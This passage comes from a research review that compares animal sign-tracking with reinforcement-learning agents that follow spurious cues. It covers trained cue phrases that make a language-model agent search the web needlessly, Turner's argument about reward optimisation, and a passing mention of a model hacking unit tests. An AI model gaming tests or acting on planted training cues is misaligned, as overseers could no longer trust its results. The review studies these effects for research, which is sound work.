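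DQN agents did well in both versions. DQN trains on a store of past steps, including early ones taken while the agent was still exploring. When Suau and colleagues cut the store from 100,000 steps to the latest 10,000, DQN agents also got worse on the ice, because the store no longer held the varied early experience.

Variety helps because it makes remembering the signal more rewarding than going by location. Suppose the agent ends up in the wrong row for its signal on a share q of its trips. Ignoring step penalties, an agent that goes by location earns (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q points per trip, and one that remembers the signal earns 1. They earn the same when q is 0, but when q is 0.1, the agent that remembers earns 0.2 points more per trip, so training rewards remembering. In the experiments, PPO agents no longer got worse on the ice when a random action replaced their own choice 20% of the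 time.

The same noise was not enough in another maze, where the agent always collects a key on its way to a door. It learns to infer from being near the door that it already has the key, and it fails if it starts next to the door. The noise may not have been enough because a few random steps would rarely take the agent to the door without the key.

Learning from old games did not protect the DQN agent in Pong either, because the opponent follows the ball in all of them. More varied behaviour can break a correlation that the agent creates but may not affect one that comes from the environment. Suau and colleagues used only tiny grids and leave open how common the problem is in realistic tasks, though they cite earlier studies in which agents based their actions on timers, their own posture or the sequence of actions they had just taken.

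### A label that sets off a web search

Reinforcement learning can teach language-model agents when to use each of their tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an irrelevant phrase in a question could control that decision. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model with 7 billion parameters, and gave it web search and a Python interpreter.

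The training set had 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, which search helps answer, and 500 problems from DeepMath, which Python helps solve. The model attempted each question eight times. An attempt earned 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of which tools it used. The training method, GRPO, then raised the probability of attempts that scored above the average for their question.

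Yang and colleagues then added one cue phrase per training run, either to all the factual questions and none of the maths problems, or the reverse. Three phrases suggested search: a label resembling an entry in a web index, the tag "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between "answer" tags, a format common in systems that look things up. Three others suggested code: the header of a Python notebook cell, the opening line of a Python script, and the tag "CODE". None of the phrases contained information about whether a question needed a tool.

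To measure a cue's effect, they gave the trained agent the same maths problems with and without the cue and compared how often it searched the web. They used problems from DeepMath and from GSM8K, a school-level set not used in training. After training with the web-index label, the agent's search rate on GSM8K was 40.1% with the label and 0.9% without it, a difference of 39.2 percentage points. On DeepMath, the label raised the rate by 19.9 points. The "REFERENCE" tag raised it by 20.1 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on DeepMath, and the instruction about answer tags raised it by 9.5 and 21.7 points, respectively. In agents trained without cues, adding the same phrases changed the search rate by less than 2 points.

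The web-index label hardly affected the agent's accuracy. The agent answered 83.0% of the GSM8K problems correctly with the label and 84.4% without it, so a test that checked only final answers would have missed nearly all the extra searching. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts a model's reasoning as a shortcut if the answer is correct with a hint and wrong without it. That definition would also miss an agent that searches needlessly and then solves the problem properly.

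The phrases that suggested code had almost no such effect. After training with these phrases in the maths problems, the agent did not use Python on factual questions much more than it did after training without cues. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the agent learned each task, since they think a cue becomes linked to a tool only if the agent learns to use that tool well. Over 30 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50%.

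Competence may not be quite the right word, since the untrained model already solved about 58% of the DeepMath test problems and 90% of those in GSM8K. Training made the agent more likely to search because searching earned more reward, and the cue was present whenever that happened. The agent's use of Python improved much less, so a cue had less improvement to become attached to. With only one tool of each kind, the experiment can't distinguish between competence and improvement as explanations, or rule out some other difference between search and Python. A useful next test would be to train the agent until its maths also improved.

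Yang and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the cues mattered by swapping them. Pairing phrases that suggested code with the factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points, although the agent had again learned to search well. Pairing phrases that suggested search with the maths problems did not meaningfully increase Python use on factual questions. The strong effects therefore required both a tool the agent was learning to use successfully and a cue whose meaning fitted that tool.

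### How reliable the cue has to be

In the main experiments, the cue accompanied only one type of question. Yang and colleagues also trained agents with the instruction about answer tags attached to a mixture of questions, and measured how much it raised the search rate on maths problems:

| Share of training questions with the cue that called for search | Rise on DeepMath (points) | Rise on GSM8K (points) |
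|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut largely disappeared between 80% and 70%. This suggests a threshold, but its exact position is uncertain because each row comes from a single training run with a single cue.

In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, but here the shortcut persisted even when the cue was misleading 20% of the time. This is probably because mistakes do less harm here. A language model that searches needlessly can ignore the results and still answer correctly, so it learns little from the exceptions.

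The remedy was to make needless searches costly. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary to answer the question, and each unnecessary call cost the agent half a point:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

A correct answer with one needless search then earns 0.5, and one with two needless searches earns 0, no more than a wrong answer with no searches. Agents trained with this tool-necessity reward searched on at most 0.3% of the maths problems, with or without the cue, and their accuracy held up or improved. These figures cover only maths problems, which hardly ever need a search, so they don't show whether the agents still searched as often as they should on factual questions. The agents also had the penalty throughout training, so the experiment didn't test whether the penalty can remove an existing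 habit.

These results come from one small model, trained for 30 steps on 1,000 questions with cues the researchers invented, and each condition was run only once. GPT-5 Nano graded the final answers during training, so its errors could have affected both parts of the reward. Cues in ordinary training data would probably be less tidy and consistent, and Yang and colleagues say their findings still need testing at larger scale and in more natural conditions.

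### Cues that change a rating

A cue can also change the answer itself. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model of similar size that takes both images and text. The model rated the technical quality of images from 1 to 5 and earned reward when its rating was close to the average human rating. The researchers added one of two versions of a phrase to each prompt. In about 90% of training examples, one version went with good images and the other with bad ones. Control models saw the same phrases in shuffled order.

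Li and colleagues then tested the models with the phrases matched to image quality as in training, with the two versions reversed, and with no phrase at all. The table gives the correlation between the models' ranking of the images and people's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

| Phrase | Matched | Reversed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image comes from a good or bad source | 0.88 | −0.03 | 0.78 |
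| Preliminary rating of 4.5 or 1.5 | 0.88 | −0.01 | 0.76 |
| Neutral sentence, repeated eight times or given once | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Letter A or B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The control models scored between 0.81 and 0.83 in every condition. The other models did better than the controls when the phrase was helpful and worse when it was reversed, so their advantage came from the phrase rather than from a better assessment of the image.

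A model can reasonably pay attention to a statement about where an image came from or a preliminary rating. The repeated sentence is a better test because its length has nothing to do with image quality, yet the longer version raised the rating of the same image by almost 0.6 points on average. This suggests that a cue's meaning strengthens its influence but isn't always necessary. Mismatched cues had only a weak effect on tool use, and the results perhaps differ because using the phrase here made the ratings more accurate and so earned extra reward. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the questions already showed which tool was useful.

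Without the phrase, the models trained on statements about the source or a preliminary rating did worse than the controls, at 0.78 and 0.76 compared with 0.82. They may have learned less about the images because the phrase already predicted the human ratings well, which would resemble the blocking seen in the agents that navigated to coloured shapes. But suddenly losing a familiar phrase might also have disrupted their ratings.

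The model already had some of this sensitivity before reinforcement learning. Changing the preliminary rating from 1.5 to 4.5 raised its own rating of the same image by 0.82 points. Training with matched phrases increased that effect to 1.37 points, and training with shuffled phrases reduced it to less than 0.01. Reinforcement learning also reduced reliance on irrelevant features in *Correlation or Causation* (2025), which followed language models during training with rewards from automatic checks of their answers. In one group, a measure of this reliance fell from 39% to about 17% over 2,000 training steps. The effect of reinforcement learning therefore seems to depend on whether acting on the cue earns reward during training.

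## How closely do these cases resemble sign-tracking?

Irrelevant phrases, an opponent's paddle and spare keys have all led agents to do the wrong thing, but such errors are not necessarily sign-tracking. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, discuss a similar problem with descriptions of language models as anxious or addicted. They argue that resemblance alone makes a machine's state only a candidate model of a human one. Researchers must also show that the machine's history caused the state, that only a process shared with people explains it, and that rival theories of this process fit less well. Of the 43 studies they audited, only three tested a theory against its rivals, and none of those tests was conclusive. Studies of cue-following agents similarly lack conclusive tests between rival explanations.

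### Scoring the cases

The table applies the five tests from the animal experiments. "Omission" here means an omission test on an agent that is still learning.

| Case | Approaches the cue | Approach is unnecessary | Learned prediction drives it | Persists under omission | Persists after devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-value simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes, by design | Yes, if ω is high | Implied by its equations |
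| CoinRun | Partly | Not in training | Partly | Not tested | Not tested |
| Cheese maze | Yes | Not in training | Partly | Not tested | Not tested |
| Keys and Chests | Yes | Only for spare keys | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pong | No | Yes | Partly | Not tested | Not tested |
| Tool use | No | Yes, on maths problems | Partly | Not tested | Not tested |

The simulated animals resemble sign-tracking most closely, but Lesaint and colleagues built them to reproduce it. None of the deep agents clearly passes even the first three tests. In CoinRun and the original cheese maze, the agent had to go to the cue during training because the reward was there, whereas a rat doesn't have to visit the lever to get its food.

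The third test has "partly" entries because the evidence doesn't show that a prediction of reward drives the approach. The pairing of cue and reward does matter, since agents trained with the coin or cheese in random places no longer simply headed for the end wall or the corner. But the CoinRun critic predicted reward at the wall, and the actor ran straight past it. In the tool-use experiment, the training method compared each attempt with the average for the same question, so the agent didn't need to learn to predict reward from the phrase.

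Language models raise a further difficulty because they may be extrapolating from their training text, which Schulz and Scheuber consider the most serious alternative explanation. A label that looks like a web index entry might prompt a search because such labels go with searching in that text. This can't be the whole explanation, since agents trained without the cues hardly reacted to them. But only phrases whose meaning suited the tool had a strong effect, so the model's earlier training probably contributed.

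Some experiments come close to an omission test. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner maze, a small share of levels punished agents for going to the corner while they were still learning. The agents kept going there until that share reached about 10%. This penalty is mild compared with that in an omission test, where pigeons lose the food every time they peck. When Yang and colleagues deducted half a point for each needless search, their agent almost never searched needlessly. The penalty applied from the start, but ten of Williams and Williams's pigeons also faced the omission rule from the start, and nine of them kept pecking.

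### Why reward might make agents pursue cues

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) gives a general reason to expect agents to pursue things that accompany reward. He doesn't expect deep reinforcement learning to produce "reward optimizers" by default, though many people assume that a capable agent trained on reward will come to seek reward itself. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward.

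In one of Turner's examples, a person presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the network is processing information about rubbish, bins and how to grasp things, so training strengthens those computations and not any aimed at the button, since none was involved. If the AI later learns what the button does, it has no particular motive to press it. Turner expects an agent to settle on "some aspect of a historical correlate of reward" before it gets to reward itself. If the goal in training is the only red object, for instance, the rewards favour going to red objects just as much as they favour going to the goal.

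This sounds a lot like sign-tracking, and it fits what the CoinRun agent did. But Turner has since narrowed the argument. He originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that come before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as untrue in general, and now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. These include PPO but not DQN.

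One objection is that training selects agents for getting high reward, so it should produce agents that want high reward. Turner replies that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people don't generally aim at that. Selection for reward also favours whatever reliably accompanies reward. Another objection is that an agent might press the button by accident early on and learn to press it again. Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do, and so concedes that early exploration could produce a reward-seeker.

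Theorems also show that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that the theorems rely on the agent trying far more things than any real agent could, and that if they applied to people, a person's learning would eventually force them to cross the world for cocaine. This reply is convincing for a complicated world, but it doesn't help explain pigeons under omission, because a pigeon has only two relevant options, pecking and not pecking, and can try both hundreds of times.

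Some of the disagreement is about how far to take the claim. In a review of the essay, Olli Järviniemi agreed that it isn't true by definition that trained agents seek reward, but later stressed that it may still be very likely, and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hacking of unit tests as an example. Turner also had a dispute with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who by Turner's account had argued in a talk that trained agents will maximise reward. A commenter suggested that Bengio meant only that training searches for a policy with high reward. Turner disagreed with that reading, though he thought Bengio had partly backed down afterwards.

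Turner and Quintin Pope developed these ideas further in shard theory. A shard is a computation that past rewards have strengthened and that steers behaviour in certain contexts. *Shard Theory*, an overview by a member of the team working on it, gives the example of a baby who happens to get a red lollipop in his mouth. The sugar triggers a built-in reward signal, which strengthens whatever computations were recently active, including one that responds to seeing a red disk. The baby then becomes more likely to reach for red disks. Because the signal is crude, it strengthens many computations, so the theory predicts that simple agents will pick up many proxies for reward.

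The evidence gives this prediction some support. The mouse in the maze responded to both the cheese and the corner, and Brown and Young's agents valued both the colour and the shape of their old goals. The CoinRun agent apparently learned nothing about the coin, but this result doesn't refute the theory, which covers only proxies that a network can represent. That restriction makes the theory harder to test, since its defenders can explain any missing proxy by saying the network couldn't represent it.

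The overview acknowledges that the theory has no good explanation of how people get better with age at recognising which of their past actions were mistakes, and the overview's author thought the theory would probably fail. Critics also complained that the theory's sound claims mostly repeated earlier work under new names. Turner has since become less committed to predicting which shards will form, because he expects the most important AI systems to be language models with tools, not networks with goals of their own.

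The main difficulty in applying shard theory to sign-tracking is omission training, in which food never follows a peck. If reward strengthens the actions that led to it, it should strengthen leaving the light alone. A crude reward signal might resolve this. If a pigeon looks at the light, holds back and gets food, a signal that strengthens everything recently active would strengthen the attraction to the light as well as the restraint, much as food raises the light's value in the feature model. This is an extension of shard theory that the overview doesn't propose.

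### What the deep agents lack

These cases differ substantially from sign-tracking. Nearly all the deep agents had stopped learning before researchers tested them, so their persistence provides little evidence about resistance to extinction.

The deep agents also went wrong mostly after the setting changed, whereas rats bite the lever in the same box and under the same rules as when they learned about it. The agents that kept heading for the corner during training are a partial exception, but they lost little by it on average. If the deep agents are ordinary instrumental learners, they should nearly stop touching the cue under omission, as in the worked example.

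Finally, these agents have no separate Pavlovian system. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) treats the two kinds of conditioning as distinct mechanisms and attributes the Pavlovian responses to evolution. Lesaint and colleagues mention chicks that failed to learn to run away from food they could see in order to get it.

A deep agent's critic learns to predict reward, but prediction is only part of Pavlovian conditioning. In *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) describe as "fictive" the common assumption that Pavlovian conditioning is about learning predictions and instrumental conditioning about learning actions. A Pavlovian prediction also triggers a response, which the CoinRun critic's high estimate at the wall did not do.

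### Misbehaviour from a single learning rule

Burgos (2015), in *Misbehavior in a Neural Network Model*, questions whether a separate Pavlovian learning mechanism is necessary. He simulated the problem that the Brelands had with their raccoon and pigs. Boakes and colleagues had reproduced the problem in 1978 with rats that had to drop ball bearings into a hole. The rats tended to chew the balls, and they took moderately less time to deliver them when the reward was water instead of food.

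Each of Burgos's networks has three inputs, for the surroundings, contact with the token, and the reward. The inputs for the surroundings and the token feed two layers of two units each, which feed two outputs. One output represents the useful act of making contact with the token, and the other represents a reflex, such as chewing. A fixed connection runs from the reward input to the reflex output, so food produces chewing without any learning. Another runs from the reward input to a unit that represents the brain's dopamine cells.

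The remaining connections between the units start weak and all change by the same rule, which applies equally to the useful act and the reflex. Connections grow stronger when the dopamine unit's activity jumps from one moment to the next, as it does after an unexpected reward, and can weaken when an expected reward fails to come. A similar signal, modelled on the hippocampus, controls learning in the earlier layers.

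Burgos built three versions, which differ only in how the reflex affects the useful act. The reflex inhibits the act in the food version and promotes it in the water version. In the version for a sexual mate, the two outputs have no direct connection. Each network first received 100 rewards in the same surroundings, whatever it did. It then had 20 chances to earn a reward, and got one only if the output for the useful act was at least half its maximum just beforehand.

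The food network earned 15% of the rewards, the water network 60% and the mate network 100%. All three produced the reflex almost all the time, but it strongly suppressed the useful act only in the food network. Fewer rewards sometimes weakened the reflex enough for the useful act to occur, and the reward that followed strengthened the reflex again. The simulated pigeons went through a similar cycle.

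Burgos designed the interference into the food network by hand, so it is unsurprising that this network did worst. The ranking of food and water matches the rats' results, but he had little basis for the wiring of the mate network. He reports one run of each network, and judged by eye that 100 repetitions looked similar. A network registers the token only when it performs the useful act, which the food network did at only three of the 20 moments that counted. Its chewing therefore seems to have been mostly a response to the surroundings rather than to the token, which makes it a poor match for a rat biting a lever.

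Even so, Burgos's networks misbehave without a separate Pavlovian learning rule, so deep agents could too. But the Pavlovian part of those networks is in their wiring, which makes reward trigger one response automatically. A standard deep agent has no such response, and reward usually affects it only by changing its weights during training. The objection therefore still stands, but it is that deep agents lack a built-in response to reward, rather than a separate way of learning.

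### An experiment that could decide the matter

No one appears to have published an omission test given to a deep agent while it is still learning yet. The published omission tests on artificial learners used small models designed to imitate animals, including the simulated pigeons and networks of the kind Burgos used.

The test could use a small grid with a lamp, a food tray and some grain. The lamp comes on for ten steps, and then food drops into the tray. The agent can also earn reward by touching the grain, so it can't solve the task by learning never to touch anything. An ordinary agent would probably go straight to the tray and ignore the lamp, so it would lose no food under the omission rule and the test would be uninformative. Some agents should therefore first earn food by touching the lamp, as some of the pigeons did by pecking. The rule then changes so that touching the lamp cancels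 the food, and training continues.

The main comparison would be between three kinds of network:

- A standard network, which can learn separate values for touching the lamp and touching the grain.
- A network with one value per object, which it uses to score every action directed at that object. Food that follows the lamp raises the lamp's value even if the agent left it alone.
- A network with the same restriction, except that an object's value changes only after the agent touches it.

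The third network is there because the second differs from the standard one in two ways: what it can represent and how it assigns credit. If the feature-value explanation is right, the standard network should almost stop touching the lamp, while the second should keep losing a good deal of food. If the standard network also kept touching the lamp, that explanation would be incomplete.

Schulz and Scheuber recommend comparing a machine with an identical copy that hasn't had the experience under study. When the experiment measures learning itself, the copy must also have the same stored experience and running statistics from training, because differences in either could affect the result. One copy would continue under the old rule, and another would switch to the omission rule. A third would get food at the same times as the omission copy, regardless of what it touched, to show whether any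 decline came from the omission rule or from less food. Researchers would need many sets of copies, each set with a different random seed, since similarly trained agents can learn different preferences.

Something other than sign-tracking could still explain why an agent keeps touching the lamp. An agent that touches it on every trial never discovers that food comes when it leaves the lamp alone, so the experimenter would have to prevent some touches. The agent might also be a slow learner, which one could check by measuring how long it takes to give up an action that reduces its reward by the same amount but has nothing to do with a cue. The experimenter should also record how often the agent approaches the lamp, as well as how often it touches it, because rats under omission switched from biting to sniffing.

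Devaluation would be a useful second test. The agent would go to a separate room, with no lamp, where the same food now gave a reward of −1. It would then meet the lamp again with no food available, but this time learning should be off so that the agent couldn't revise its response during the test. But the network uses the same weights in both rooms, so learning that the food is bad might change its response to the lamp as a side effect. Training a copy of the agent to avoid an unrelated object instead would show how large this effect was.

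*Predictive representations* (2024) notes that devaluation tends to reduce rats' lever pressing after moderate training but not after extensive training, when the pressing seems to have become a habit. Researchers should therefore test the agent at several stages of training. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) adds that the same action can come from pursuit of the outcome, habit or both. It also notes that some recent accounts attribute habits to repetition instead of model-free learning.

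Even if the agent did stop, it wouldn't necessarily be planning. In *Behavior analysis and revaluation*, Donahoe and Burgos describe the standard inference that if an animal presses less after devaluation, it has learned to associate the press with the food. Burgos says that his kind of network has also simulated revaluation, but he finds it unclear whether the network contains any such association. The devaluation test is therefore most informative alongside an omission test. An agent that stopped touching the lamp under omission but kept touching it after devaluation would seem to be acting out of habit. If it kept touching the lamp in both tests, despite enough trials to discover that leaving it alone brought food, the resemblance to a sign-tracking rat would be hard to dismiss.

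## When do built-in fast responses make an agent safer or quicker to learn?

A standard deep agent has no built-in response to cues, so it has to learn by trial and error which places are dangerous and which are worth visiting. Some animals have built-in responses that spare them some of this learning. Rats, for example, innately avoid a compound in the urine of carnivores, as Grbic and Risi point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (2020). Several groups have tried to give artificial agents similar responses.

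A simple example shows why built-in responses might help. Suppose an agent that has learned nothing yet can move in four directions or stay put. All five actions have a value of 0, so softmax picks each of them 20% of the time. One move leads into danger and another leads through a useful doorway. If the designer subtracts 2 from the dangerous move's score and adds 2 to the doorway's, then with a softmax slope of 1 the agent chooses the dangerous move about 1% of the time and the doorway about 70%. The built-in responses work before the agent has any data, and they narrow exploration to the more promising options.

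Both effects would be just as strong if the doorway led nowhere. We can therefore learn little about other settings from this kind of experiment unless we know whether its cues were reliable and who made sure they were.

### Adding a bias to the choice

One way to build in a response is to adjust the score of an action just before the agent chooses. Dayan and colleagues' early model did this with a bonus for acting, and the simulated rats do it with the value of the lever. Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, adapted the idea for machines such as drones:

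score(action) = Q(state, action) + β × g(action)

Q is the usual learned state-action value, and β sets the strength of the bias. The term g depends on where the action leads:

- +|V(state)| if it leads into a "gate", such as a door, from a place with no clear line to the target
- −|V(state)| if it leads into an area without GPS
- 0 otherwise

V(state) is the learned value of the agent's current location. The bias has to differ between actions, or it would cancel out, as the two bonuses would have in the pigeon example.

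The vertical bars remove the sign of V, so experience can change how strongly the bias pushes the agent but not the direction, which the designers fixed. If an area without GPS turned out to be an excellent shortcut, V would rise next to it and the bias would push the agent away harder. The agent would take the shortcut only if Q outweighed the bias.

The bias also takes effect later than in the five-action example. V usually starts at 0, so the bias does too, and it has no effect until the agent has some experience. Shan and colleagues report that in the first episode some agents got caught in loops or entered the areas they were meant to avoid. But V can become useful sooner than Q, because the agent has to learn only one number per location for V and five for Q, one for each action.

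### Searching for a radio beacon

The same group tested this kind of agent in two simulations. The first, reported in *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026), placed four agents on a grid of 24 × 36 one-metre cells, where they had to locate a hidden radio beacon. Gates gave the agents a clear line to the beacon, which improved their measurements. In areas without GPS, an agent's estimate of its own position had an error with a standard deviation of 10 metres in each direction. Entering a gate earned 5 points and entering an area without GPS lost 5.

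Guidi and colleagues compared four designs over 60 runs, counting how many steps the team needed to finish each mission. The instrumental-only agents learned slowly and varied most between runs. Agents with the Pavlovian bias became competent far earlier. Agents with a planner but no bias started slowly because they first had to build a model of the environment, though in the long run they did better than the instrumental-only agents. The combination of all three was the fastest and most consistent. Guidi and colleagues present these results as learning curves, without numbers for the size of the differences.

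Shan and colleagues made a similar comparison over 40 runs, with 8 points instead of 5, and the combined design stabilized after about 200 episodes. The bias also affected the final routes. Agents with a planner but no bias found the beacon, but their routes skirted the edge of the area without GPS. Agents with the bias turned away well before reaching that area.

The combined agents also came to rely less on their planners than the agents without the bias did. In both designs, a separate rule gives more weight to whichever system, the planner or the model-free learner, has recently predicted more accurately. Shan and colleagues argue that the bias kept agents out of places where rewards were hard to predict, so the model-free learner made smaller errors and received more weight. This suggests that a built-in response can improve what an agent learns as well as what it does, by changing the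 experience it learns from.

In these experiments the cues also earn points, which makes it harder to tell what the bias contributes. Shan and colleagues seem to have given the points to the agents without the bias too, since they say those agents skirted the area because the penalty spread slowly through their Q values. The points could also create a loop like the one in the bicycle experiment. As written, the rule gives an agent 8 points each time it enters a gate from a place without a clear line to the beacon. With a discount of 0.98, stepping out and in again forever would be worth 8 / (1 − 0.98²), or about 202, ignoring smaller rewards and penalties, while completing the mission is worth 100. The trained agents did complete their missions, in 31 steps in one example, so something evidently kept them from exploiting the loop. Guidi and colleagues mention a related method that gives potential-based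 bonuses once the agent has met a useful cue, and these would remove the loop.

The designers made the cues reliable. Gates gave a clear line to the beacon, areas without GPS added error, and the beacon stayed in the same place. Shan and colleagues also assume that the agents already have a radio map with the doors marked and know which cues predict success. Guidi and colleagues describe an exploration stage in which agents could learn this by recording the reward that follows each cue. The experiments therefore measure how much a correct cue helps, which seems to be a lot early in training, but not how well an agent copes with a misleading one, such as a door that leads to an empty room.

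Approaching a gate helps the agent reach its goal, so it is not sign-tracking. Guidi and colleagues suggest that a future team might include both sign-trackers and goal-trackers, but they haven't tested whether such a team would do better.

### A reflex triggered by a prediction

A bias only makes an action more likely. A reflex decides the action outright, and one can attach it to a learned prediction with a very simple rule:

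if the prediction of the event is above a threshold, do action 1

otherwise, do action 2

In Pavlovian control, the agent learns a prediction that triggers a fixed response. Similarly, learning changed when Pavlov's dogs started to salivate, but not the salivation itself. Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *The Frost Hollow Experiments*, trace this approach to work by Modayil and Sutton in 2014 and a later study by Dalrymple and co-workers.

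The right threshold depends on how long the response takes. A robot that needs three steps to reach shelter has to set off while the hazard is still at least three steps away. If the threshold is too high, the robot leaves too late, and if it is too low, the robot keeps abandoning its work unnecessarily.

An agent built this way can learn quickly because its prediction doesn't depend on reward. It can improve its prediction of when a storm will come at every step, whatever it is doing, whereas learning what to do about the storm would require trying various actions and seeing how much reward each one earns.

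Pilarski and colleagues tested a version of this idea in a simulated winter clearing with seven positions in a row. The middle position was sunny and gave 0.5 units of heat per step, and 6 units earned 1 point. Occasionally a cold wind blew, and the agent lost all its heat unless it was sheltered at one of the two ends. The sunny position was three steps from either end, so an agent that stayed there until it felt the wind could not reach shelter in time.

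One program learned to predict the wind and used a fixed threshold to turn its prediction into a yes-or-no warning. A second program received the warning, with no built-in information about what it meant, and learned by reinforcement where to move. Only the step from prediction to warning was built in, so this is evidence that learned predictions are useful more than evidence for fixed reflexes. Pilarski and colleagues also built an agent with a true reflex, which moved to shelter at every warning and to the sun otherwise, but they used it mainly as a baseline.

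Without a warning, the learning agent earned nothing, even after 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, whether the wind came at regular, random or slowly drifting intervals. With warnings based on learned predictions, most versions earned points consistently. The main exceptions were versions whose predictors tracked time poorly. For example, a predictor that counted in a fixed cycle worked perfectly with a regular wind but did not help when the intervals varied.

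With a regular wind, the predictions became stable quickly, within about 500 steps, or half an episode. One version estimated the number of steps until the next gust. Its estimate started at 0, so it gave false warnings for roughly the first 100 steps. False warnings are probably better than missed gusts when the hazard is serious, and the designer can favor them through the choice of starting value.

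In an easier version of the task, 4 units of heat earned a point. When the wind was regular, eight calm steps separated the gusts, so an agent that stayed in the sun throughout collected 8 × 0.5 = 4 units. It earned the point just before the wind arrived and had no heat left to lose, so sheltering was pointless. Agents without warnings learned to stay in the sun. Agents with perfect warnings did worse, and Pilarski and colleagues suggest that learning to ignore information is harder than learning without it.

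In this easier task, the warning was completely reliable and the wind still took away any heat the agent had, but sheltering was no longer worth the effort. A designer who builds in a response therefore has to be right both that the cue predicts the event and that the response suits it. The learning agent could in principle have learned to ignore the warnings, which an agent hard-wired to dash for shelter could never do.

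### An evolved instinct that corrects the learner

A built-in response can also correct an action after the learner has chosen it. One such method, called a shield, monitors the agent's actions and corrects any that would break a safety rule. Grbic and Risi point out that someone has to write those rules in formal logic beforehand, and they tried to evolve the correction instead.

Their agent has two neural networks that receive the same input. The policy network proposes a movement and learns during the agent's life. The instinct network proposes its own movement and also puts out a number s between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the policy's proposal to keep:

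final movement = s × policy's movement + (1 − s) × instinct's movement

Suppose the policy proposes moving 0.1 to the right, towards a hazard, while the instinct proposes 0.1 to the left with s = 0.2. The result is 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.06, so the agent moves left. The agent computes this separately for each of the two directions it can move in. In the evolved agents, the instinct mostly redirected movements near hazards rather than simply suppressing them.

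The agents lived on a small square map with four hazardous zones. Each had to learn to reach one of four goals that it could not see, using only a reward that rose as it got closer. An agent lost 10 points for every step in a hazardous zone. Grbic and Risi evolved populations of 480 agents. In each generation, every agent tried to learn to reach each of the four goals by reinforcement, and the best 10% became parents of the next generation. Their offspring inherited the starting weights of both networks with small random changes, but nothing that a parent had learned during its life. The instinct network changed only between generations. Grbic and Risi also evolved agents without an instinct network. These agents still inherited starting weights that made later learning fast, which is a form of meta-learning.

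They then gave each kind of agent a short period of exploration and one learning update. The table shows averages over 20 repetitions:

| Agent | Distance score | Steps in hazardous zones |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy and instinct | −3.9 | 0.05 |
| Evolved policy, never had an instinct | −11.3 | 0.03 |
| Evolved policy with its instinct removed | −8.2 | 8.6 |
| Random policy with the evolved instinct | −13.7 | 33.4 |
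| Ordinary reinforcement learning from scratch | −13.3 | 75.9 |

The distance score adds up the agent's distance from the goal over up to 20 steps, so scores closer to 0 are better. The goals were about 0.64 units from the start, and an agent that never moved would score about −12.7. Ordinary reinforcement learning had therefore achieved nothing useful after one update, and the agents that evolved without an instinct did only slightly better on average than standing still. Their scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.4, so some probably did much better.

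Agents that evolved without an instinct avoided hazards just as well as those with one, but only the agents with an instinct also got close to the goals consistently. A likely reason is that an agent with a single network must use the same weights to stay safe and to learn a new goal, so evolution may favour agents that hardly explore. A separate instinct corrects dangerous movements, so the policy can try bolder ones.

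The bottom half of the table shows how much the two networks depended on each other. Removing the instinct made the evolved policy worse on both measures, but that policy had evolved with an instinct to correct it, so the comparison exaggerates what an agent loses by never having one. Combining the instinct with a random policy cut the steps in hazardous zones by more than half compared with learning from scratch. Grbic and Risi say that the instinct alone can steer such an agent away from hazards, but the agent still spent an average of 33 steps inside them, which is far from safe.

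The hazards were perfectly reliable here too, because they stayed in the same places throughout evolution and testing. The instinct network received the agent's coordinates as well as readings from eight sensors that detected nearby hazards, so it might have learned the locations of the four forbidden zones rather than a general response to hazards. Only a test with the zones moved could distinguish the two. The test also used the same four goals as evolution.

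Evolving safe behavior took 3.84 million steps per generation (480 × 4 × 2,000), and early generations had to enter the hazards for evolution to select against it. This is acceptable if evolution happens in a simulation that matches the real setting closely enough. When there are no hazards, the extra network doesn't help, and the agents with instincts took longer to evolve in that version of the task.

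### Fear as an added punishment

The responses described so far act directly on the agent's choices. A designer can also build in a judgement, such as "this looks dangerous", and give it to the agent as extra reward or punishment. The agent still has to learn how to act on it.

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried this in a simulated street in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*. The agent has to walk along a pavement to a goal. Stepping into the road ends the episode without a penalty, so the reward doesn't indicate why the episode ended. An episode lasts at most 150 steps, and the agent gets more reward the sooner it reaches the goal.

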